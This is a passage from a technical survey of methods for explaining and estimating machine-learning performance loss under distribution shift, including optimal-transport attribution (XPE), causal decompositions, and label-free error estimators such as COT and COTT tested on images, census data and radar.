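The null comparison also helps correct feature shares. In the example with 50 features, chance alone gives each feature an average squared change of about 1, and the feature that rose by 1 has about 2. Subtracting the null value leaves roughly 1 for that feature and roughly 0 for the others, which matches the true shift.

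However, random halves understate ordinary variation, because deployment data come from a later period and two months of business differ even when nothing important has happened. Comparing two earlier months with each other gives a more realistic baseline.

Repeating the calculation on resampled data shows whether an explanation depends on a few examples. Stein and colleagues' stability test is a stricter version of this check.

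A coupling can pass this check and still be wrong. On the two moons at 90 degrees, the exact coupling had an average error of 1.33, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 over 20 random repetitions. The error was consistent because it came from the ground cost.

The analyst should therefore also vary the ground cost, for example by scaling the features by their interquartile range instead of their standard deviation, using plain distances instead of squared ones, or taking embeddings from a different network. If the leading feature changes between equally reasonable costs, the data do not determine which feature leads, and an operator should not repair a pipeline based on that result.

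A more direct test is whether matched points agree on information that the matching did not use. Halmos and colleagues matched about 84,000 spots in a slice of one mouse's brain with spots in the corresponding slice of another, using only their positions, and compared the activity of five genes between partners. The cosine similarity was 0.81 for one gene and between 0.49 and 0.80 for the other four, at least twice what two faster approximate methods achieved. An operator can do the same by leaving a column that should not have changed, such as a customer's region, out of the ground cost and counting how often partners agree on it. The count must be compared with that for random partners, who will also agree some of the time.

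An operator who has known pairs should hold some of them out of ReshapeOT and use them to test the coupling. Ten customers who appear in both periods are enough to show when a coupling sends most of them far from their actual positions in the later period.

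## Attributing a performance loss from damaged cameras and missing data

Dirt on a camera lens changes some of the pixels in every new photograph. WaX would show which pixels changed and by how much, but an operator deciding whether to clean the lens needs to know whether the dirt causes the model to make errors. Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), a method from Decker and colleagues, uses the coupling to estimate this without deployment labels.

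### How XPE divides a loss

XPE works on one deployment example at a time.

1. Compute the optimal coupling between training and deployment data. For a deployment example $x$, take the training example $x'$ that shares the most weight with it. XPE treats $x'$ as what $x$ looked like before the shift.
2. Borrow the label $y'$ of $x'$ and assume that it is also the correct answer for $x$.
3. For a set of features $K$, build a hybrid input that has the deployment values for the features in $K$ and the values of $x'$ for all the others. Run the model $f$ on it and compute the loss against the borrowed label:

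$$v(K)=\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_K,\,x'_{\bar K}),\,y'\big).$$

4. Calculate each feature's Shapley value from these losses.

The hybrid is the training example when $K$ is empty and the deployment example when $K$ contains every feature. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the losses on these two examples, which is the estimated change in loss for this pair.

Suppose a model has two features and its loss is 0.1 if neither has shifted, 0.1 if only feature 1 has, 0.5 if only feature 2 has, and 0.7 if both have. Averaging over both orders, as before, attributes 0.1 of the 0.6 rise to feature 1 and 0.5 to feature 2.

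XPE's shares depend on the model, unlike the WaX shares. In the four-point example from the first section, the model that uses only feature 1 classifies every hybrid correctly, so XPE gives both features a share of 0, although $W_2$ is 2. The model that adds the two features misclassifies the point $C$ as soon as feature 2 shifts, so XPE attributes the whole performance loss to feature 2.

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible sets $K$, too many to evaluate for an image with 784 pixels, so Decker and colleagues approximate the Shapley values from a sample of 3,000 sets.

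### What the borrowed label assumes

XPE assumes that the shift changes the inputs but not the correct answers. Decker and colleagues call a shift ε-approximately label-preserving if some map $T$ moves the training inputs onto the deployment inputs and, for every training input $x$, the label probabilities at $T(x)$ in deployment are within ε of those at $x$ in training. They measure this gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any one event.

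If the loss always lies between −1 and 1, the estimate from labels borrowed through $T$ is then within 2ε of the true deployment loss. The proof is short. Deployment inputs have the same distribution as $T(x)$ for a random training input $x$, so

$$\begin{aligned}\text{true loss}&=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{dep}}(\cdot\mid T(x))}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(T(x)),y)\big],\\ \text{estimate}&=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{train}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(T(x)),y)\big].\end{aligned}$$

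The inputs and predictions are the same in both lines, and only the label probabilities differ. Changing them by ε moves at most ε of the probability from one label to another. Each unit moved changes the average loss by at most 2, the distance from −1 to 1. The gap is therefore at most 2ε for every $x$ and on average.

For an error rate, which lies between 0 and 1, the same argument gives ε instead of 2ε. The theorem doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss, which Decker and colleagues use in their image experiments, because that loss has no upper limit.

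Like λ in the earlier bounds, ε cannot be measured without deployment labels. If every label flips and the inputs stay the same, ε is 1, but XPE matches each example with itself, assigns it the old label and estimates no change in performance.

Both the real change and the map the solver finds have to preserve the labels. Dirt on a lens doesn't turn a 4 into a 9, but a solver that matches a dirty 4 with a clean 9 will give the dirty image the wrong label.

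The hospital example from the section on bounds shows what XPE assumes. The model predicts illness for anyone with a fever. Of every 100 training patients, 45 are ill with a fever, 15 are well with a fever, 5 are ill without one and 35 are well without one. When the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 84%, the true error is 23% under covariate shift and 12% under label shift.

If fever is the only feature, the optimal coupling leaves as many patients as possible unchanged and moves 24 from "no fever" to "fever". If the solver picks them at random, about 3 of the 24 are ill and 21 are well. The model now predicts illness for all 24, which adds 21 errors to the 15 it already made on well patients with a fever. It also misses the 2 ill patients who still have no fever. XPE therefore estimates an error rate of 38% and attributes the rise to fever.

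This would be correct if a faulty thermometer had added fever readings at random, but much too high if the hospital were admitting more people with fevers. The unlabelled data are the same in all three cases, so the operator needs other information to tell whether the instrument or the patients changed.

### Using the model's uncertainty instead

Decker and colleagues also propose a variant that needs no label, Explanatory Performance Proxy Estimation (XPPE). It replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's output,

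$$v(K)=-\sum_{c} f_c(x_K,x'_{\bar K})\,\log f_c(x_K,x'_{\bar K}),$$

where $f_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the model is split evenly and 0.06 when it is 99% sure. A feature gets a large share if shifting it makes the model less certain.

XPPE still uses the coupling to build the hybrids, so a bad matching affects it too. It also misses confident mistakes, because the entropy stays the same when a model goes from assigning 99% probability to the right class to assigning 99% to a wrong one.

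### Tests on damaged images

For the main test, Decker and colleagues trained a small image network, LeNet, on handwritten digits, clothing, organ scans and chest X-rays. They then damaged the test images in eight ways that mimic camera faults or changes in the surroundings: brightness, contrast, fog, two kinds of random noise, spatter, dotted lines and zigzag lines.

They compared XPE and XPPE with two simpler methods, both based on ordinary Shapley values for the model's prediction. One measures how much these values differ between a deployment example and its match. The other keeps the values only for features whose distribution has changed according to a statistical test.

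To compute the faithfulness score, the experimenters restored random sets of 64 pixels to their values before the damage, then correlated the shares of the restored pixels with the resulting reduction in loss. In a second test, they deleted the 5% of pixels with the largest shares from each image, retrained the network and measured how much of the damage's effect on the loss remained. A value of 0 means that the damage no longer raises the loss, and a value above 1 means that it raises the loss more than before.

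| Images | XPE faithfulness | XPPE faithfulness | Highest baseline faithfulness | Loss increase left after removal: XPE | XPPE | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.45–0.82 | 0.48–0.77 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.87 |
| Clothing | 0.58–0.82 | 0.04–0.57 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Organ scans | 0.27–0.81 | 0.01–0.48 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.25–0.79 | 0.07–0.49 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 2.00 |

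XPE's faithfulness scores were far higher than those of the baselines on all four datasets. It did best on dotted lines, impulse noise and zigzags, scoring between 0.68 and 0.82. Its scores fell as low as 0.25 on brightness, contrast and fog, which change the whole image.

The removal test gave weaker results on the medical images. On chest X-rays, removing the pixels that XPE ranked highest still left the retrained network with 96% of the loss increase. XPE may nevertheless have identified those pixels correctly, since its faithfulness was reasonable. On organ scans, removing XPPE's pixels helped less than removing those of either baseline.

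The faithfulness test may also be easier than it looks. Decker and colleagues define the score using the true undamaged image, but their appendix describes taking the replacement pixels from the estimated one, which XPE also uses to calculate its shares. Where the coupling picks the wrong partner, the same wrong image would then be used to calculate the shares and to test them, which would favor XPE. The coupling assigned the right label to more than 85% of the images under every kind of damage. A label error of up to 15% is small compared with the effect of severe damage, but large for an operator looking for a rise of two or three points.

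XPE's explanations are easy to interpret for some images. In one, a zigzag joined the two upper ends of a 4 and the network classified it as a 9. XPE highlighted only the part of the line that closed the gap, while the other methods also marked irrelevant areas. In healthy chest X-rays that the network misclassified as pneumonia, XPE highlighted white spots inside the lungs. Decker and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often its explanations are this clear.

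These tests used only synthetic damage, which suits XPE because each corrupted image has a clean original with the same label, so the label-preserving assumption holds by construction. A new photograph from a real camera has no clean original in the training data. Its match shows a different object, and the hybrids combine pixels from the two pictures.

### Speech and missing values

In the speech experiment, Decker and colleagues used real recordings but created the shift by choosing the speakers. They trained a network to recognize spoken digits using only recordings of men, then tested it on men, on women, and on an equal mix of both. They matched examples by the network's embeddings and calculated shares for 32 frequency bands rather than for each of the more than 51,000 inputs.

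Men's voices typically have a fundamental frequency of 85 to 155 Hz, and women's 165 to 255 Hz. As the proportion of women rose, a larger fraction of XPE's and XPPE's shares fell in these two ranges, while the baselines' fractions hardly changed. This pattern could alert an operator to the shift even without a record of the speakers' sex. However, the researchers already knew which frequencies to look at, and each training or test set had only 12 speakers. They also didn't test whether the frequencies with the largest shares caused the errors.

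Missing data gave the weakest results. For each of four tabular datasets, the experimenters picked a random column, blanked a quarter of its values in 500 test rows and filled the gaps with the column's training average, a common practice. They then correlated the column's share in each row with the actual change in the model's loss.

The experiments used a boosted-tree model and a neural network on each dataset. XPE's correlation was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight cases and 0.43 in the other. XPE beat both baselines every time, but a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation between rows. XPPE's correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.42, and it did worse than one of the baselines in both bank-marketing cases.

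The matching is a likely reason that optimal transport can fail to attribute a loss to missing data. If a customer's unusually high spending is missing and is replaced by the average, the customer will probably be matched to another with average spending. Spending then appears not to have shifted, and any difference in loss is attributed to other features. An operator could find this fault more easily by counting the missing values.

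The adapted k-sparse method, the least faithful of the three that Bewley and colleagues compared on census data, used a similar Shapley calculation.

### Borrowing labels step by step

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, tests the label borrowing alone on shifts that build up slowly. XPE matches the latest data directly with the training data. The follow-up instead matches each period with the one before it and multiplies the couplings together, so that labels pass along a chain of small steps.

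Chaining the matches helps when small changes add up to a large one. The exact coupling fails on the two-moons data after a large rotation, but after 2 degrees nearly every point is still closest to its own class. Koebler and colleagues rotated the moons by 200 degrees in 100 steps and compared a neural network's estimated accuracy with its true accuracy. The average error was 0.23 for direct matching and 0.10 for the chain. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, the errors were 0.22 and 0.10.

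On photographs from a subset of ImageNet, direct matching had an average error of 0.135 over seven kinds of gradual change, the highest of the six label-free methods compared. The chain had the lowest, 0.054. The comparison covers only estimates of accuracy, but XPE divides an estimate of the same kind into shares, and if the total is wrong, at least some of the shares must be wrong.

The team also tested a real shift with a model that identifies the sex of people in American yearbook portraits. They trained it on portraits from 1930 to 1934 and tracked its accuracy to 2013. Accuracy stayed nearly constant until 1966 and then dropped sharply, perhaps because men began to wear their hair longer. Of the methods tested, only the chain followed the drop, though it needed some true labels to follow the later recovery.

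The chain assumes that inputs close to each other in consecutive periods have similar label probabilities. Its worst-case error is the sum of the possible errors at each step, so it can grow with every period. It also requires data from the intermediate periods, so it can't help if the change happens overnight.

### Dividing a change with a causal graph

Other methods describe a shift as changes in the processes that generated the data, instead of matching examples. They need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The methods use this graph to factor the joint distribution into the distribution of each variable given its direct causes. Each factor is a mechanism that can change while the others stay the same.

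*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain a change in data. The KL divergence between the old and new joint distributions is the sum of one term per mechanism, so each mechanism's contribution is its own term. To explain a change in one variable, such as a shift in average income, the paper uses Shapley values to divide the change among the mechanisms.

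Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to the same 1994 census data as Kulinski and Inouye. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all of the income difference between men and women came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education have different jobs. The graph omits caring for children or relatives, which the paper mentions as an influence on women's careers. A different graph could give a different answer, and they warn that if the data cannot determine the graph, they also cannot determine each mechanism's share of the difference.

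*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a model's loss. To estimate the loss when only some mechanisms have changed, it gives more weight to training examples that are more typical of the changed mechanisms. Reweighting leaves each person's data unchanged, while XPE builds hybrids. It also fits the hospital with more flu admissions, where the mix of patients changes but no individual's temperature does.

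The data alone can't replace the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two versions. The inputs cause the labels in the first, and the labels cause the inputs in the second. In both versions, the average of the cause rises and the model's loss increases by the same amount. The whole increase is attributed to the inputs in the first version and to the labels in the second.

The main case study used a model trained on intensive-care records from four hospitals in the Midwest of the United States to predict whether a patient would die, and tested on records from four hospitals in the South. The researchers removed many older patients from the Midwestern data before training to create a known shift. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in loss to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the increase by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the 250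 Southern records or on both datasets combined. This is evidence that the attributed shares can guide a repair. The other 70% or so of the increase had no known cause against which to check the attribution.

The method also needs labels from both places, data on every variable in the graph, and overlap between the training and deployment data.

### Splitting a drop into covariate and concept shift

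*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does not use the graph and divides the drop more coarsely, into a part that comes from different inputs and a part that comes from a different relationship between inputs and labels. That relationship can only be compared for inputs that occur in both datasets, so the paper defines a shared population, which gives most weight to inputs that occur often in both, and goes from training to deployment in three steps.

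Suppose that 75% of training patients and 25% of deployment patients are young, and the rest are old. The model's error on young patients is 10% in both training and deployment. Its error on old patients is 30% in training and 50% in deployment, so its overall error rises from 15% to 40%. Cai and colleagues' formula gives a shared population that is half young and half old.

| Step | Error before | Error after | Meaning |
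|---|---|---|---|
| From training patients to the shared population, with training labels | 15% | 20% | More of the familiar but harder cases |
| From training labels to deployment labels, same population | 20% | 30% | Concept shift |
| From the shared population to deployment patients, with deployment labels | 30% | 40% | More cases that were rare in training |

Concept shift accounts for 10 of the 25 points and the change in patients for 15. This split depends partly on convention, because the two shifts interact and no single split is uniquely correct. The subgroup method from *Who experiences large model decay and why?* changes all the inputs first and then the labels, which gives 10 points to the inputs and 15 to concept shift.

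The three steps suggest different repairs. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to concept shift. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. Adding it raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%, so the apparent concept shift was due to the missing variable.

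In another test, the training data covered all ages but had too many people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop in accuracy to a change in the inputs, and re-weighting the data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data had no one over 25, the method attributed the drop mostly to unfamiliar cases. Re-weighting can't add people who are missing from the data, but collecting new data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

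The method also explained why aligning embeddings had not helped on satellite images. Training a network to make old and new images hard to tell apart reduced the loss from changes in the embeddings, but increased the loss from changes in the relationship between embeddings and labels. The section on bounds described this danger as a rise in λ.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it divides | Deployment labels | What else the analyst must know or assume |
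|---|---|---|---|
| XPE | Estimated change in loss, among features | Not needed | The matching finds each example's earlier version, and labels do not change |
| XPPE | Change in the model's uncertainty, among features | Not needed | The same matching, and that errors make the model less certain |
| Budhathoki and colleagues | Change in the data, among causal mechanisms | Only if the label is one of the variables | The causal graph |
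| Zhang and colleagues | Change in loss, among causal mechanisms | Needed | The causal graph, data on all its variables, and overlap |
| Cai and colleagues | Change in loss, between covariate and concept shift | Needed, enough to evaluate a model | Some overlap |

The methods that use labels are more trustworthy but can start only after the labels arrive. XPE can run on the first day, but its result is then a hypothesis about which sensor or column to inspect.

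Several newer methods reduce what the analyst must supply. The subgroup method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* doesn't need a detailed causal graph. It keeps a variable on its list of possible explanations unless the data rule it out, so a small sample can leave a long list. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) looks for the few features whose relationship with the label has changed, a kind of shift that XPE cannot detect. It needs only a small number of deployment examples.

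*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) re-weights the training data until selected features have the same distribution as in deployment, and searches for a small set of features that accounts for the shift. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, it suits a change in the mix of cases better than a damaged sensor. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a causal graph to separate the effect of a new scanner from that of a new annotation protocol. Comparing images by matching them could reveal the new scanner but not the new protocol, which changes only the labels.

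The hardest case for the operator is still when a fault and a real change produce the same data. Leest and colleagues object that neither the causal methods nor the label-preserving ones explicitly distinguish the two. In their streaming example, recorded listening falls to zero for some users. XPE would match these users with earlier, active users and use the earlier users' labels, which is right if a failed database join caused the zeros and wrong if people have stopped listening.

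*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) suggests following such an alert through a map of the software and its surroundings. The operator first checks the pipeline that produces the activity data. If the pipeline is working, a decline in service quality could explain the drop in listening. If no known outside cause explains the drop either, its source remains ambiguous and may still be internal.

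## Estimating a classifier's error rate without labels

An operator who must wait weeks for labels often wants to know what share of the model's predictions are now wrong before asking why. Leest and colleagues list several ways to estimate this share, such as re-weighting the labelled training errors, using the model's own confidence, or training a second model before deployment to predict performance under simulated shifts. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) analyses and tests Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), which starts from the model's confidence. COT transports the model's output probabilities instead of its inputs, and the minimum transport cost is the error estimate.

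### Matching outputs with labels

For each deployment input $i$, a classifier outputs a probability $p_{ik}$ for every class $k$. COT gives each input a label, or splits it between labels, so that the labels occur in the same proportions as in training. The ground cost of giving label $k$ to input $i$ is the largest gap between the output and a list with 1 for class $k$ and 0 elsewhere. This gap always equals $1-p_{ik}$, because the probabilities of all the other classes add up to exactly that. With $n$ inputs, and $\pi_k$ for the share of class $k$ in training, the estimated error is

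$$\min_P\ \sum_{i,k}P_{ik}\,(1-p_{ik})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k P_{ik}=\tfrac1n,\quad \sum_i P_{ik}=\pi_k,\quad P_{ik}\ge0.$$

COT finds the labelling that matches the old class proportions and has the highest average probability under the model, then subtracts that average from 1. It needs no stored training inputs, only the class proportions.

Lu and colleagues apply temperature scaling before using the model's outputs. They divide its raw scores by a constant, chosen so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out training data.

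Suppose a classifier outputs $(0.9, 0.1)$ for three deployment inputs and $(0.2, 0.8)$ for a fourth, and the training labels were split evenly between the two classes.

| Output | Cost of label 1 | Cost of label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), three inputs | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 0.8), one input | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Two inputs must get label 1 and two must get label 2. The assignment with the lowest average transport cost gives label 2 to the last input and to one of the first three. That average is the estimated error rate, $(0.1+0.1+0.9+0.2)/4=0.325$. Giving label 1 to the last input would raise the average cost to 0.675.

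### Why average confidence comes out too low

The simplest label-free estimate of the error rate is 1 minus the average confidence, where confidence is the highest probability in each output. Here that gives $(0.1+0.1+0.1+0.2)/4=0.125$.

Lu and colleagues show that average confidence is the same transport calculation with different labels. It matches each output with the model's own prediction, which is always the closest label to that output. Matching the outputs with any other set of labels gives at least as large a total distance, so COT never gives a lower error estimate than average confidence.

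In the example, the model predicts class 1 for three of the four inputs. If the true labels are still evenly split, at least one of those predictions is wrong, so the true error is at least 0.25. The estimate of 0.125 must then be too low, but the average-confidence calculation cannot reveal this because it uses only the model's own confidence. The estimate stays low when a model starts to predict one class too often but remains confident.

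The pseudo-label shift is the share of predictions that would have to change for the predicted class proportions to match the true ones. In the example it is 0.25. On artificially corrupted photographs, Lu and colleagues found that the error of average confidence grew with the pseudo-label shift. They have no proof that one must grow with the other.

### When the class mix has really changed

Now suppose that three quarters of the deployment inputs belong to class 1 and that the model's probabilities are accurate. The true error is then 0.125, which matches the average confidence estimate. COT uses the same outputs and training proportions as before, so its estimate is still 0.325, more than two and a half times the true error.

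The hospital example from the section on bounds shows how much the error estimate depends on the cause of the shift. Half of the training patients are ill, and the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% in training to 84% after the shift. A calibrated model predicts a 75% chance of illness for patients with a fever and 12.5% for the others.

| Cause of the extra fevers | True error | Average confidence | COT |
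|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 23% | 23% | 40% |
| Label shift | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Faulty thermometer that adds fevers at random | 38% | 23% | 40% |

COT is designed more for a broken instrument than for a new population. Its estimate is close to the true error only for the thermometer, where half of the patients are still ill. XPE, which borrows labels, estimated 38% there. COT's estimate is also a little high before any shift, at 25% against a true error of 20%, because the model predicts illness for 60% of patients when 50% are ill.

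A changed class mix can throw the estimate off by at most the share of labels that changed class. This follows from the triangle inequality, since moving one label to a different class has a transport cost of 1. In the four-input example, a quarter of the labels changed class and the estimate was 0.2 too high. An operator who is sure that the class mix has moved by at most two percentage points can treat COT as uncertain by two points for this reason. One who is unsure can recompute the estimate for several plausible class mixes.

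### What the lower bound guarantees

Let $d$ be the pseudo-label shift. The true error is at least $d$, since $d$ is the cheapest way to pair the predictions with the true labels, and the real pairing can't be cheaper. If the class mix has not changed, COT is at least $d/2$. The argument takes two steps:

- Any coupling must give at least a share $d$ of the inputs a label other than the predicted one.
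- A class that the model did not predict has a probability of at most one half, so each of those labels costs at least one half.

Average confidence has no such lower bound. If a model gives 99% probability to class 1 for every input and half of the inputs belong to class 2, the estimated error rate is 1% with average confidence and 50% with COT.

The factor of one half is the best possible. Suppose the classes are evenly split and the model predicts class 1 for everything, with 100% confidence for true members of that class and 51% for the rest. The true error is 50%, but COT estimates 25.5%, just over half of that. If the class mix has also changed, the guarantee weakens to $d/2$ minus the share of labels that changed class.

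The larger gap is that $d$ captures only the errors that change the class proportions. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a model calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat with full confidence. The predicted proportions match the true ones, so $d$ and COT are both 0, while the true error is 100%. Every label-free method must fail on some shifts if the shift can be of any kind, and COT fails on shifts like this one.

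### Counting large costs instead of averaging them

Averaging the transport costs causes trouble of its own. Lu and colleagues found that even on data where a model performs very badly, many inputs have a cost near 0, which drags the average down. Their variant, Confidence Optimal Transport with Thresholding (COTT), counts instead:

1. On held-out training data, solve the transport problem and choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of inputs with a cost of at least $t$ equals the model's known error.
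2. On deployment data, solve the problem again and report the share of inputs with a cost of at least $t$.

If the threshold were 0.5, one of the four inputs in the example would have a cost above it, so the estimated error rate would be 0.25. COTT needs the held-out labels only once, before deployment. However, the proven lower bound applies to the average cost, not to the count of inputs above the threshold, so it doesn't cover COTT's estimate.

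### Results on images and text

Lu and colleagues tested both versions on eleven datasets. Some shifts were synthetic, such as blur or changed brightness at five levels of severity. Others introduced new subgroups of a known class, such as huskies when the model's only training examples of dogs were golden retrievers. The rest came from real differences in data collection, such as tissue slides with different stains.

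The strongest competing method was the thresholded confidence of Garg and colleagues, which picks a threshold in the same way but applies it to the model's confidence and does not use transport. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true error, in percentage points. The results for thresholded confidence are from the version that scores confidence by entropy.

| Data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | COT | COTT |
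|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, new collections | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Entity-30, new subgroups | 27.6 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tissue slides | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

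COT beat average confidence on every dataset, and COT or COTT had the smallest gap in 13 of the paper's 17 comparisons. The table leaves out two more collections with new subgroups because their published gaps are identical for seven of the eight methods, which looks like a copying mistake.

The advantage is largest on shifts where thresholded confidence badly underestimates the error. On some of the Nonliving-26 shifts, thresholded confidence estimated an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%. But plain COT was worse than thresholded confidence on new subgroups, so much of the gain there comes from combining transport with the threshold.

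COTT overestimated the error on online comments because the class proportions there differ between training and deployment, which violates its class-mix assumption. Re-weighting held-out errors by how often each confidence level occurs gave an estimate that was off by only 0.9 points.

In a test on seven of the datasets, Lu and colleagues randomly drew new, mildly different class proportions. A transport estimate still had the smallest gap in 12 of 13 comparisons. However, COTT's gap on corrupted CIFAR-10 rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, putting it behind both COT and thresholded confidence.

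*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by another group, supports the ranking. It tested estimators on 18 shifted test sets, using networks saved at several stages of training. COTT had the smallest average gap of any existing method, 6.72 points. The paper's own method, FRAP, had a gap of 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with a similar model, SigLIP. FRAP blends the classifier's probabilities with those of the outside model and measures how well the classifier agrees with the blend. This adds information that COT lacks, but only when the outside model can recognize the classes, which is more plausible for photographs of animals than for a company's customer records.

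COTT's average over the 17 original comparisons was about 4.0 points, so it did worse in the newer test, although the two datasets differ. An estimate of 12% does not rule out a true error rate of 18%.

### How many examples an estimate needs

*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the first short paper on the method, varied the number of deployment examples from 100 to 10,000. COT beat thresholded confidence when there were about 1,000 examples or more. The paper recommends at least 2,000, with an average of 10 or more per class, and suggests splitting larger datasets into batches of that size and averaging the estimates. An exact solver handles a batch of 2,000 within seconds. The later paper used batches of up to 10,000, which took about ten seconds each.

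With one or two examples per class, COT deteriorated, while thresholded confidence hardly changed. A likely reason is that a small sample's class mix differs by chance from the mix COT assumes. If a perfect, fully confident classifier receives 100 random inputs from 100 equally common classes, about 37 of the classes will be missing from the sample. COT must still assign each class's label to one input, so about 37 inputs get a wrong label and the estimated error is about 37%. The estimate falls to about 12% with 1,000 inputs and 4% with 10,000. With 10 classes and 2,000 inputs, it is just under 3%.

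For an imperfect classifier the effect is smaller, because assigning the wrong label to an uncertain input adds less to the estimate. Still, an operator whose classifier has many classes should run COT on random batches of held-out training data of the same size and measure how far the estimate exceeds the known error.

### A test on radar at sea

Labels are especially hard to get in radar. A detector decides whether an echo comes from a target or from clutter, such as reflections off waves, and it is hard to check whether a distant echo was a ship. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) estimates the detector's error with two methods called POT and TPOT. Their formulas are the same as those of COT and COTT, so the study tests Lu and colleagues' methods on new data.

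A radar at Yantai, on the Chinese coast, made the recordings from 12 to 15 November 2022, in seas that ranged from fairly calm to rough (sea states 2 to 5). The dataset has 71 groups of recordings, each 65.5 seconds long. The real targets were two steel buoys and passing cargo ships, and the researchers added echoes from one simulated target.

They chose two groups from each of the four sea states and trained a separate neural network on each group. They used the 70 other groups as deployment data for each network, which gave 560 error estimates to compare with the true error rates. The simplest task was to tell targets from clutter. Harder versions added target types, up to five classes.

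If most deployment groups have a low error, an ordinary average of the gap mostly reflects those groups. Zang and colleagues therefore sorted the groups into intervals by true error, averaged the gap within each interval, and then averaged the intervals. The table gives this balanced gap in percentage points.

| Method | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
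| Re-weighted held-out errors | 32.0 | 34.5 | 35.9 | 36.0 |
| Held-out error plus the fall in confidence | 31.5 | 32.5 | 33.7 | 35.1 |
| Thresholded confidence, top probability | 27.1 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| Thresholded confidence, entropy | 27.1 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| POT | 3.8 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

The baselines underestimated the error, especially when it was high, which is when a detector most needs retraining. The gap between their estimates and the true error grew with the pseudo-label shift, while POT's gap showed no clear trend. With more classes, many estimates from average confidence and thresholded confidence fell below half the pseudo-label shift. POT's estimate can't fall below that value when the class mix is unchanged.

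The size of the advantage probably depends partly on the setting. POT assumes that the class proportions stay roughly the same and only the clutter changes. The buoys stayed in place for all three days, so the share of echoes from targets may have varied little. That share would be much less stable for a radar overlooking a busy shipping lane. The 560 estimates also reuse 71 recordings from one radar over one long weekend, so they are weak evidence about other sites.

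POT's gap more than doubled when the number of classes rose from two to five. With several target types, a detector can mistake buoys for ships about as often as ships for buoys, and these errors cancel out in the class proportions. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss such errors, as with the swapped cats and dogs. They leave a controlled test, in which the class mix stays fixed while the error rises sharply, to future work. So far, the radar results show only that the method works when a detector's mistakes lean towards one class.

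### Estimating more than accuracy

An overall error rate can also be the wrong number to estimate. If one echo in a hundred comes from a ship, a detector that misses every ship can have an error rate of only 1%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool called MOVAL, which estimates sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model finds), precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and other measures besides accuracy.

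MOVAL uses the model's confidence rather than optimal transport. It calibrates each class separately, because a model trained on unbalanced data tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages several calibrated confidence scores. The researchers tested it in 6,572 settings across six tasks, from photographs of skin lesions to brain and heart scans.

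On the three classification tasks, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 3.1 points with MOVAL, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. For the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, MOVAL reduced the gap from 20.6 to 14.8, which is still large. The combination of scores MOVAL uses varies by task and measure. If the researchers chose each combination after seeing the test results, part of the improvement comes from that choice.

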